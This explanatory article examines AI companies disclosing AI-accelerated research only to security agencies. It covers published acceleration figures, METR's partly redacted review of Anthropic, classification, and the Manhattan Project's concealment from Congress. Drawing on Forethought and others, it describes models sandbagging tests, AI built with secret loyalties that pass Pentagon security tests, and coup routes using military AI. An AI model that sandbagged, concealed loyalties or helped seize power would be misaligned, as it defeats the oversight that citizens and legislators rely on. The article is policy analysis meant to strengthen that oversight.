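# AI acceleration disclosed to national security agencies but not to legislatures or the public

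## Who is told when AI speeds up AI research

AI-driven acceleration is the speed-up of AI research that comes from AI systems doing part of the work. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use their own models to write code, monitor training runs and analyse experiments. Often these models are not available outside the company. Using a model inside the company, before or without a public release, is called internal deployment.

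Outsiders learn how fast AI research is going only if someone inside tells them. Executive-only disclosure means telling the executive branch's defence and intelligence agencies something that the legislature and the public do not learn. For example, suppose a company finishes training a model in the spring and does not announce it. By the summer the model does much of the company's research, and progress that used to take two years takes one. The company briefs the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence and code-breaking. The officials classify their notes and use what they heard when they advise the president. Members of Congress read about it in a newspaper the following winter, if they learn about it at all.

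No public evidence shows that an American company has disclosed AI acceleration to national security agencies while withholding it from Congress and the public. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on acceleration, and companies have briefed some members of Congress. But the companies choose most of what they publish, and Executive Order 14409 has provided a classified channel since 2026 through which the NSA reviews models with advanced cyber abilities.

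### What the companies have published

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means only that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervise it, as the Associated Press explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The figure is therefore a share of tasks, not a measure of research speed, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating.

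In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (an agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself). The company cautioned that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, and that agents spent very little of their output on high-level planning.

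OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, gave newer figures. Between March and October the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) noted OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not explain the whole rise. The same article reported that staff who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited every core idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to people.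 For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent.

Other companies disclose less. Elon Musk said in March that each successive Grok model "is built by the one before it" and that people were gradually dropping out of the loop, but he gave no measurements. The press has begun to treat the subject as a hidden one. In *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race to Build Self-Improving AI*, published in *Time*, Perrigo (2026) described a study as a rare look at how the companies pursue recursive self-improvement (RSI), which they also warn about. In RSI, AI systems help to build their successors, and each successor helps more.

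These numbers share a weakness, because the company that makes the model also picks the measure, collects the data and decides whether to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Outsiders cannot get the missing evidence by testing the models on sale. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, pointed out in 2026 that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up as of August, while Anthropic's own benchmarking had put its Mythos models on a new and higher trend. Anthropic had conceded in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can.

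### An outside check, with most of the evidence removed

The closest thing to an independent measurement came on 5 November from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff. Its central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz on thezvi, reproduces much of METR's text.

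The estimate rests partly on a benchmark index that Anthropic keeps for all its models. Since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the change. It attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, about 80% of it according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, though it said its view on bottlenecks had changed several times as more data came in.

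Three unreleased Anthropic models were essential to this finding. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* listed them by the codenames METR received, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, with training runs that ended in July, August to September, and September to October. Mowshowitz argued that someone looking only at public models could still claim that the rate of progress had not changed, but that including the internal models refutes this. If he is right, people outside the company could not have detected the acceleration by testing the released models, however carefully.

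Staff who used the strongest internal model told METR that they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. That is much more than a doubling of pace would suggest. The gap may arise partly because AI speeds up some steps, such as coding, while slower steps still limit the overall pace; OpenAI made a similar point about its own metrics. It surely also arises partly because people judge their own productivity badly. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and in November it again called such self-reports hard to interpret.

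METR could publish its conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that its findings did depend on redacted material, and that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The full version was about a hundred pages long. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

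The reader must therefore trust METR more than METR itself thought ideal. One reason to trust it is that, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, it relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it model access and usage credits. Another is that it reported disagreement within its own team. However, Anthropic invited METR to do the work and withheld some information that it considered too sensitive even for METR.

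The public version of Anthropic's August risk report gave less detail about how much AI was speeding up research than the private version that METR read. Anthropic plans to have stronger protections against theft and closer internal monitoring in place by the time AI compresses two years of progress into one, a threshold it set itself. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of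 mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. No published number was false, but a legislator with only the public text would have come away more reassured than the company's own analysts were.

### How official secrecy works

Anthropic's handling of METR's report was commercial secrecy, and the American government had no part in it. Classification is a separate system. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could damage national security. The levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, the last for information whose release could do "exceptionally grave" damage. A reader needs a clearance at the right level, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know the contents for their work. A special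 access programme also requires approval from the programme's managers, whatever clearance a person holds.

A company's measurements of its own research do not become classified just because they are sensitive. Once the company briefs an agency, however, officials may classify their own assessment of what they heard, particularly if they combine it with intelligence about foreign laboratories. They may also withhold the company's material from the public as confidential business information under the Freedom of Information Act. That act does not authorize them to withhold anything from Congress, but a committee has to know that a document exists before it can ask for it.

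A classified briefing is a meeting in a secure room where officials present classified information to people entitled to hear it. Phones stay outside, and notes usually stay in the building. Members of Congress need no clearance because their office entitles them to access, but their aides do need one. Members cannot repeat what they hear to voters or the press. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in debate, but their chamber can still discipline them.

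Most secret matters reach Congress through the intelligence committees, which the Senate set up in 1976 and the House in 1977 to oversee the intelligence agencies. Together they have a few dozen members, out of 535 legislators. By law the president must keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. For the most sensitive covert actions, which are secret operations abroad that the government does not acknowledge sponsoring, the president may for a time tell only the Gang of Eight. This group consists of the four party leaders of the two chambers and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. They can object in private but cannot tell colleagues why a bill has become urgent, and they generally attend briefings without the aides who might understand a technical subject.

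These reporting arrangements do not clearly cover AI research. A private company's training run is not an intelligence activity on any ordinary reading of the term, although an NSA operation that used the resulting model probably would be. So when a company tells the NSA how fast its research is going, it is far from clear that anyone has a standing duty to tell the congressional intelligence committees.

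### What each audience can do with the knowledge

The company can act first. It can slow down, tighten security, or press ahead and keep its best model to itself. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) explained the appeal of the last option, which is that a firm whose model speeds up research has little reason to sell rivals the same tool. Only the company can see whether its restraint works. OpenAI restricted work on Astra on 7 August, and in the following week the computing power it gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% within the training workloads it analysed, but increases for other models offset about 85% of that fall. Anyone who had heard only that OpenAI was restricting Astra would have guessed at a much larger slowdown.

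Security agencies can test a model, help protect it from foreign spies, use it themselves and warn the president. Delaney and Acharya stressed that no private company can match the government's experience in defending against hostile states, which is a good reason to tell the agencies early. But the agencies cannot pass laws or approve their own budgets, and it is not their job to decide how fast a society should move. IFP reserved that kind of decision for "democratically accountable political leadership".

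Congress can hold hearings, subpoena documents, fund civilian expertise and change the law, but all of these take time. If METR's central estimate held for a full two-year Congress, that Congress would see about four years of progress at the old rate, and news that arrived a year late would miss about two years of that progress. Mowshowitz, taking up a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full report.

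The public includes voters, outside scientists who could find errors in the companies' figures, and investors, who had a direct interest in November, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. OpenAI has argued that the law should require it and its competitors to track progress towards RSI publicly, so that decisions about it rest on informed debate. But rival developers and foreign governments can also read anything made public. IFP thought this concern manageable for most measurements, because leading companies in the United States and China probably already know the general technical facts, and it would withhold only certain breakthroughs. McCandlish was worried about revealing the causes of the speed-up, and his company let METR publish the rate. The dispute is therefore over the evidence needed to check the rate, which legislators could examine in a closed session without revealing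 it to Anthropic's competitors.

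## How telling only security agencies could concentrate power

A company that tells only the NSA how fast its research is speeding up gives one more institution important information, but this could be dangerous. Most of the argument for that danger comes from three publications. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines how a very small group might use AI to seize a state. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, examines internal deployment and was written for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an AI Futures Project essay by its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, argues directly against secrecy.

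Executive-only disclosure is a side topic in the first two, and the full argument comes from putting the three together. It runs in five steps:

1. A company gains a private lead. Its unreleased models are well ahead of anything outsiders can test, and the gap widens because those models do much of the research.
2. The company briefs the White House and the security agencies about its lead, and nobody else.
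3. The company and the agencies come to depend on each other. The agencies want the models, while the company wants protection, energy and contracts.
4. The people who would normally object (legislators, judges, journalists, outside scientists, the company's own staff) know too little to do so.
5. Officials or executives use the models against domestic rivals, such as political opponents, critics or competing companies.

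The worst outcome requires every step, so a critic can rebut it by refuting any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the first step had an even chance of happening and each later step had an even chance of following from the one before. The probability of all five would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3%. Though low for most purposes, that is a high probability for the end of democratic government. Harm can also come earlier. Congress could pass a bad law because it lacked information, even if nobody ever used a model against a political opponent.

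### A private lead

AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive workers at an AI company. Stix and colleagues argued that a company able to automate AI research might earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it, even without the advantage of keeping it from competitors.

Outsiders could miss the resulting speed-up. Until now they have followed AI progress partly by watching companies buy chips and build data centres, but software can improve without new data centres. Stix and colleagues therefore thought that an intelligence explosion, meaning a very rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI, might give no visible warning outside the company. Events have partly supported this view, since METR could measure Anthropic's acceleration only because Anthropic gave it access.

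AI companies commonly finish a model months before releasing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically pass between the first appearance of a new ability and its announcement. When research goes faster, the same delay hides much more progress.

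Suppose algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, the pace Stix and colleagues used. After a year, a company can reach the same performance with a third of the computing power for training. If efficiency starts at E₀, it is E₀ × 3ᵗ after t years. Now suppose a company says nothing for two months, or one sixth of a year.

At the normal pace, the company hides 2 × 1 = 2 months of progress, so its algorithms are 3^(1/6) ≈ 1.20 times as efficient as outsiders believe.

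At three times the normal pace, the company hides 2 × 3 = 6 months of progress, measured at the old rate. Its algorithms have become 3^(1/2) ≈ 1.73 times as efficient.

Stix and colleagues imagined an AI system that raised a company's yearly gain from 3 times to 9 times. Since 9 is 3 × 3, tripling the yearly gain would double the company's pace, giving it two ordinary years of progress in one. Tripling the pace would require a yearly gain of 27 times, or 3 × 3 × 3.

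| Pace of research | Efficiency gain per year | Progress hidden by two months of silence, in months at the normal pace | Efficiency gain hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3× | 2 | 1.20× |
| Twice normal | 9× | 4 | 1.44× |
| Three times normal | 27× | 6 | 1.73× |

METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic only loosely matches the middle row, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, not algorithmic efficiency. At three times the normal pace, Kokotajlo's usual delay of three to nine months would hide progress that would take 9 to 27 months at the normal pace. Two months at the faster pace would produce six months of normal progress, so a competitor that started level and stayed at the normal pace would be four months of normal progress behind.

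At the normal pace of AI progress, a four-month lead wouldn't let anyone overthrow a government, but the alarming scenarios assume a much faster pace. Forethought cited an estimate by Tom Davidson, one of its researchers, of a 40% chance that software improvements alone would deliver three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. That is nine times the normal pace on average, and two months of silence at that pace would hide 18 months of progress. Forethought compared a four-month lead under these conditions to the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. However, AI research is not yet fully automated, and OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the longer research tasks.

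Competition is the usual reason to doubt that one company would get far ahead. A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought a sudden jump unlikely and expected many companies to be pursuing the same goal. Forethought also gave reasons for doubt. Only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. Latecomers can sometimes catch up with little computing power, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model, and theft also spreads abilities. But Forethought judged these factors weaker than the ones that favor a single leader, which are rising costs, accelerating research and the possibility that a government merges the leading projects into one.

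A company can leave the public and Congress badly informed just by having more advanced AI than they know about, and such gaps already exist. To overpower everyone else, it would also need a lead over all its competitors, and in 2026 several American companies are close to one another in AI capability.

### An exclusive briefing

Kokotajlo defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expected that when a company first built it, only a few internal teams, the leadership and the security staff would know. He thought the leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors speeding up and a forced shutdown, so they would try to keep it secret for longer than usual while using it to build stronger AI.

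Kokotajlo argues that even company leaders with the worst intentions would want to tell the White House. If they don't and an employee blows the whistle, the president may become alarmed and close the project. If they go to him first, explain that the technology is dangerous and ask for help in keeping it from China, he will see the whistleblower as a traitor. The White House could then help to prevent leaks or discredit them. It would also hesitate to bring in many outside experts, because each one might leak, and without them the president could not judge the company's safety arguments.

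Honest executives worried about Chinese spies would make the same visit and say much the same thing, so the president can learn very little about executives' motives from the visit.

Foreign governments might well learn of the project before Congress did. Kokotajlo expected the Chinese Communist Party to find out through spying, no matter what Americans were told. He pointed to the atomic bomb project of the Second World War, which stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

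Kokotajlo's prediction depends on his interpretation of executives' motives, but companies also have reasons to disclose their progress. They attract customers, investors and recruits by advertising their models' abilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published acceleration figures in 2026. Kokotajlo conceded that AGI might be hard to hide, for instance if training it required learning from millions of customer interactions.

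Security agencies could also end up being the only ones briefed without any plan to deceive, because nobody clearly has the job of telling Congress. This is probably more likely than deliberate deception. Forethought noted that even an AI project inside the government might not share information with the legislature by default, and urged legislators to ask for it and, where necessary, to require it.

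Stix and colleagues recommended a briefing of roughly this kind. Under their proposal, called targeted transparency, a company would write a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests, before using the model internally. It would then share the important information with selected people, including cleared staff and "relevant government agencies". The proposal doesn't specify which agencies, so a company could satisfy it by telling only the NSA, or by also telling the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's civilian office for testing AI models.

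### Mutual dependence

The same paper suggested that a company could tell the government about its internal models in return for access to energy and better security, and described this exchange as good for both sides. Security patronage is the broader term for the executive giving a company contracts, protection, energy, computing power or favourable legal treatment in return for access or cooperation.

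The company needs electricity for its data centres and help against foreign intelligence services. It may also want the government to restrict its competitors. Forethought observed that national security could be a plausible justification for such restrictions, particularly during a war or a cold war.

The larger a company's lead in AI, the more the government will need that company. If its models are far better than the rest, the armed forces will want to build on them, and may have to ask the company to check its own products because nobody else will have the expertise. Stix and colleagues described how this could shift power without anyone intending it. As officials come to rely on a company's AI for important strategic work, the people who control the AI gain influence. The company may even advise the government with the help of internal models that nobody outside can examine.

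Secrecy makes such an arrangement harder for the agency or the company to leave. If Congress knew of it, members could question the price, fund an alternative or forbid parts of it. When only the agency and the company know, the agency would lose the model by leaving, and the company the agency's protection. Officials who have kept quiet about a company's risky decisions also have a reason to stay quiet.

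But an agency with several suppliers depends much less on each of them. An agency that quarrels with one AI company in 2026 can turn to another, and dealings between these companies and the government have included pressure as well as favours. Mutual need can even be a safeguard. Forethought thought contracts a promising way to spread influence, because a contract can give both the company and the government the power to veto dangerous projects. Each side checks the other if the company can refuse unlawful requests from officials and the agency can refuse reckless deployments by executives. The danger comes when the two agree at the expense of people excluded from their discussions.

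### The loss of outside checks

In Kokotajlo's account, a few dozen people would assess whether the newest AI could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and selected officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. This group would face choices in which a legislature would expect a say. Kokotajlo's examples were whose side the AI should take if the company and the government disagree, whether the security team may use it to find out which employees are leaking, and whether to retrain it until it stops reaching a research conclusion that embarrasses the people in charge.

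He compared the situation to the atomic bomb project, when physicists calculated whether the first test might ignite the atmosphere. He expected arguments about AI to have similar stakes but fewer calculations to settle them.

Some checks come from inside the company and depend on how many employees can use the model. Stix and colleagues distinguished access for the whole company, for selected teams, and for a handful of leaders. The fewer people have access, the fewer potential witnesses there are, with almost none if only the leaders have it. Forethought expected access to narrow because companies will treat stronger models as more dangerous and will need fewer human researchers once AI does the research. Leaders might also conceal how good their models are by instructing them to underperform in tests (known as sandbagging), and outside auditors with weaker AI tools might not notice.

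According to Stix and colleagues, regulators and labour unions would also have trouble, because regulators write rules slowly and unions have little leverage over a company that hardly needs human workers.

Most of these checks still work in 2026. Anthropic's employees talked to METR, and METR disclosed the redactions. People still set the research priorities at the leading companies, so many of them know what is going on. Congress keeps its legal powers even if no one briefs it, but if only the executive branch is told, members lack the information that would prompt them to use those powers. Most secrets come out eventually, but this one might matter even if it were kept only briefly. If AI progress were three times as fast as normal, a secret kept for six months would hide a year and a half of progress at the normal pace.

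Kokotajlo feared two outcomes. In the first, which he thought most likely, the AI is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend, but the small group believes it is safe. He argued that a larger number of outside researchers would be far more likely to spot the problem, and estimated that they would bring ten to a thousand times as much brainpower to it. In the second, the AI does what its owners want, which gives them unprecedented power over everyone else.

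He referred readers to an ending of *AI 2027* for each of these. *AI 2027* is a fictional scenario that he and several colleagues published in 2025. The "race" ending illustrates the misaligned AI. In the "slowdown" ending, the developers pause at the last minute and fix the problem, which leaves a tiny group in control of an obedient AI. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that even this supposedly good ending was a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for.

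A story is weak evidence that something will happen, but parts of this one are forecasts that readers can compare with events. Stix and colleagues cited the scenario's estimates that AI would make algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026, and that automated researchers would be almost as good as the best human experts at research engineering by early 2027. METR's estimate for Anthropic is broadly compatible with that path, although METR used a different baseline and measure. METR's result lends some support to the scenario's pace of AI progress, but it isn't evidence for the political events the scenario describes.

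### Use against domestic rivals

Forethought identified three ways in which advanced AI would make a coup easier. The first is singular loyalty. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers willing to obey, and AI that replaces them could be loyal to one person. The second is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. A chief executive could order an internal model to build a hidden allegiance into its successors, and the army might later deploy them. The third is exclusive access, where a few people have far better AI than everyone else for hacking, weapons design, persuasion or strategy.

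Forethought then described four routes to a coup by military AI:

- commanders deploy systems designed to obey one leader above the law;
- the military buys systems with secret loyalties;
- someone with superior hacking tools takes control of the military's systems;
- a small group secretly builds an army of its own.

The first three are possible only after a country has widely deployed autonomous weapons. A fifth route does not require them, because a leader can use AI to plan an ordinary coup or gradually wear down democratic institutions. Forethought's examples are AI help with propaganda, political strategy and finding weak points in constitutional safeguards.

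Executive-only disclosure most directly raises the risk of exclusive access. If officials know about a model that Congress and the opposition party don't, they can ask to use it on national security grounds, and nobody will ask why the other side doesn't have it too. The first uses might look modest. A president's staff could have the model study an opponent's finances, plan a campaign or draft legal theories that stretch the president's powers. Kokotajlo suggested that the people in charge might also worry about standing trial for earlier reckless decisions and ask their AI how to avoid it.

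This last link is the most speculative. Forethought said that its risk factors depend on AI far more advanced than the systems of 2025, and that it was unclear how large an advantage AI would have over people in politics and strategy. Models have improved a lot since, but nobody has shown that one can reliably win elections or outmanoeuvre experienced politicians.

A briefing on the pace of AI research does not give an agency control of a model. The agency still needs the company's cooperation, or a legal power to compel it, before it can use the model on anyone. People's willingness to take part matters too. Forethought attributed the rarity of coups in mature democracies to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to do the same. Abuses subtler than a coup need far fewer willing people. American security agencies used secret powers against domestic critics in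 the twentieth century, without any AI, and that record makes such abuse more plausible than the technology alone would.

### Why telling the agencies may still beat telling no one

None of the three writings argues for telling the government less. If a company tells nobody about its model, its executives go unwatched, and Forethought counted the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to stage a coup and considered them the greatest source of secret loyalties. An agency that knows about the model can at least warn the president if the company behaves strangely. Stix and colleagues also wanted companies and governments to prepare joint emergency plans, which is hard to do if officials don't know the model exists.

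The reply is a good one, but it assumes that the agency can judge what it hears, and a large lead weakens that assumption. Forethought wrote an illustrative story set in 2030 in which the American government runs a single AI project, an idea with supporters in Washington. The project's head gradually replaces its human researchers with AI that answers only to him, then hides a loyalty to himself in the systems he supplies to the military. The Pentagon's security tests don't detect it, and his robots eventually surround the White House. The executive branch knows about the project, and even owns it, but still fails to check the man who runs it.

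The agency also has to be independent enough to object. Career testers at a civilian office such as CAISI would probably raise different concerns from the president's political aides, and two agencies that both knew the facts could contradict each other. Kokotajlo's worry was about "select people from the executive branch", a much smaller group than the whole government. Even a competent and honest agency may need oversight, and bodies such as courts and congressional committees can't provide it unless they know there is something to check.

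### Three states of affairs compared

The table shows how the main risks change depending on who knows about the acceleration. The rankings are judgements based on the arguments above. They assume that people who know are aware of a model's abilities and the speed of research but don't have access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which would let anyone who had them run it).

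| Risk | Nobody outside the company knows | Only the security agencies know | The legislature and the public know too |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state steals the model | High, because the company defends itself alone | Lower, because the agencies can help | Also lower, if the company keeps weights and methods secret |
| Company leaders use the model to gain power | Highest | Lower, unless officials side with them | Lowest |
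| Officials use the model against domestic rivals | Low, because they don't know it exists | Highest | Lower |
| A small group overlooks a serious fault in the model | Highest | Somewhat lower, if the agencies test well | Lowest, if outside scientists can study the model |
| Competitors copy the company or race harder | Low | Low | Higher, by a disputed amount |
| Society has no time to prepare | High | Nearly as high | Lowest |

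Of the three options, telling only the security agencies carries the greatest risk of abuse by officials. On most other risks it is at least as good as telling no one, so someone who fears a rogue chief executive or Chinese theft more than a lawless president can reasonably prefer it to silence. Telling the legislature and the public is better, or about as good, on everything except how much competitors and foreign states would gain. The choice between wider disclosure and telling only the agencies therefore depends largely on the size of that gain.

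Kokotajlo once thought that openness would speed up a dangerous race, but he came to believe that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could and that China would learn the main facts anyway. He thought that most of what a company published about its safety reasoning would either be known to Chinese intelligence already or not help China go faster. He also predicted that executives and officials would exaggerate the harm from disclosure. His argument is weaker for competitors inside the United States, which are less able to spy than a state is. Even if they are already working as hard as they can, a published result could show them which approaches are worth pursuing.

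His proposals are meant to let outsiders learn about a company's AI without letting them steal it. Chief executives would promise never to train AGI in secret. Once a company's models passed a set score on certain tests, the company would publish the results of its best internal system. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model still in internal use. The company would also publish and update a safety case, a structured argument that its models do not endanger the public. Employees could criticise the safety case openly without asking permission.

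Forethought considered full publicity the best protection against a coup, but accepted that national security, the risk of misuse and commercial secrets would sometimes rule it out. In those cases, it wanted the information shared with many of the company's employees, officials in the executive, expert bodies and legislators from all the major parties. The public might still learn little, but opposition legislators would have the same information as the president.

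## The atomic bomb project and the proposals to repeat it for AI

Forethought's second-best option, in which legislators from each party share a secret with the executive, resembles what the War Department did with the atomic bomb in 1944. The Manhattan Project, the army's wartime programme to build the bomb, is a well-documented case of officials working out how little they could tell Congress while still getting its money. Several writers and one official commission have proposed the project as a model for AI. They admire its speed and scale, but most say little about how it treated Congress.

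### How the money passed through Congress

President Franklin Roosevelt approved the full industrial effort on 28 December 1942. The report he received that month from Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed wartime research, had itemised only $500 million. The government eventually invested more than $2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

The executive may spend only what Congress appropriates, so the War Department first paid for the project with funds that Congress had voted under other headings. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), Robert Patterson, the department's under secretary, reminded Henry Stimson, the secretary, that the money had come from the Corps of Engineers, the army's construction branch, and from "Expediting Production", a fund that Patterson supervised. Neither heading was false, since the Corps built the plants and the bomb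 was a kind of munition, but a member of Congress would not have learned from them that a new weapon was being developed.

By 1944 officials feared that Germany was moving faster, and they could no longer divert enough money, so they asked the leaders of Congress for $800 million specifically for the bomb. Catie Edmondson, who covers Congress for the New York Times, described the request in *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, a Statecraft interview about her research.

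In February Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, met the three leaders of the House: Speaker Sam Rayburn, majority leader John McCormack and minority leader Joseph Martin. In June Stimson and Bush met four senators. Alben Barkley and Wallace White led the two parties, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, one from each party, sat on the committee that approved spending. The two meetings included seven legislators, though Edmondson gave the number as seven or eight. Even eight would have been about 1.5% of the 531 members Congress then had.

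Officials asked the leaders to hide the money and discourage questions about it. The $800 million went into the 1944 military spending bill under "expediting production", and the committee's report on the bill explained the item with a paragraph about giving the armed forces modern equipment. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found no questions about it. One senator objected to a provision he thought was unrelated to military spending. The hearings focused on subjects such as the training of cadets.

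The leaders knew too little physics to judge the request itself, so they relied on their judgment of the men who made it. Thomas wrote in his memoirs that he had never come across the word "fission" before the meeting. Rayburn had never heard of Bush. One senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to tell even his own staff where he was going, so he could not have brought an adviser. Marshall's presence impressed the House leaders most, and Stimson was very disappointed that Marshall could not also come to the Senate meeting.

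The secret nearly got out through one of the legislators who knew it. Rayburn later told a historian that he had seen the legislator talking to a reporter and looking guilty. He took the reporter aside and told him that a good American would not write about it, and the story never ran.

Barton Bernstein, an emeritus professor of history at Stanford, complained that Edmondson had mostly rediscovered what historians already knew, made errors and ignored much of the scholarship, as Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024) reported. His criticism is a good reason to be careful with the anecdotes and any claim that she solved a mystery. The main outline does not depend on her work. Patterson's memorandum dates from the war itself, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said after the war that congressional leaders had buried the money in spending bills.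 The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* adds that they told colleagues the money was for the war effort and beyond questioning.

The memorandum also shows that a larger group of members knew the project existed but not what it was. In closed sessions, Patterson and Marshall had told the House subcommittee on military spending that the large sums under the two headings were for a secret project.

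### Members who asked

From March 1941 Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, chaired a special committee with a formal mandate to investigate the defence programme. The committee had become known for finding waste. In June 1943 it began to inquire about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the army was about to build the Hanford plutonium works. Groves had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site alone. According to OSTI's *Harry Truman*, an Energy Department history, Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for it. He told Stimson that he did not need to know more if the plant had a specific purpose and Stimson thought it was all right.

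The committee was less compliant than its chairman's answer suggests. Patterson recorded that it had once decided to visit Pasco and that the department refused. Truman still did not know about the bomb when he became vice president in January 1945. Stimson told him only after Roosevelt died in April, and less than four months later the United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima by Truman's decision. No sitting member of Congress belonged to the Interim Committee, which advised him on how to use it.

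Albert Engel was harder to put off. He was a Republican congressman from Michigan who sat on the subcommittee for military spending and paid for his own trips to inspect army sites. Early in 1944 he insisted on visiting the project to check stories of waste, and Patterson talked him out of it for the time being. By February 1945 the project employed 120,000 people and was struggling to recruit more, and constituents were bringing their representatives rumours about extravagant housing. Patterson warned Stimson of "growing restlessness and impatience" among members of Congress who could find out nothing officially.

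That month Patterson asked another House subcommittee, which handled requests for extra money, for permission to move more funds into "Expediting Production". In closed session, he said the money was for a highly secret project that the president had ordered and that mattered greatly for winning the war. When asked about the cost, he said the department had spent $1.2 billion. He declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee raised no objection.

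Engel did object. On 24 February Patterson and Groves met him in the office of John Taber, a fellow Republican. Richard Wigglesworth, another member of the subcommittee that had just heard Patterson, was also there. Patterson reproached Engel for dictating a letter about the project to a stenographer. He then told the three congressmen that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that Bush and other people of the highest standing backed it and the country's most capable industrial companies were doing the work. Engel replied that it was his duty to ask what the department was buying with public money, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

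Engel had chosen a good moment, because the House was to debate the extra money the following Wednesday and a speech from him could have made the project public. Taber and Wigglesworth had suggested showing him a rough breakdown of costs for land, housing and roads. Patterson recommended doing so, believing it would "satisfy him for the time being". Engel could have used the breakdown to check whether the army was overpaying for roads, but not to learn what the roads were for.

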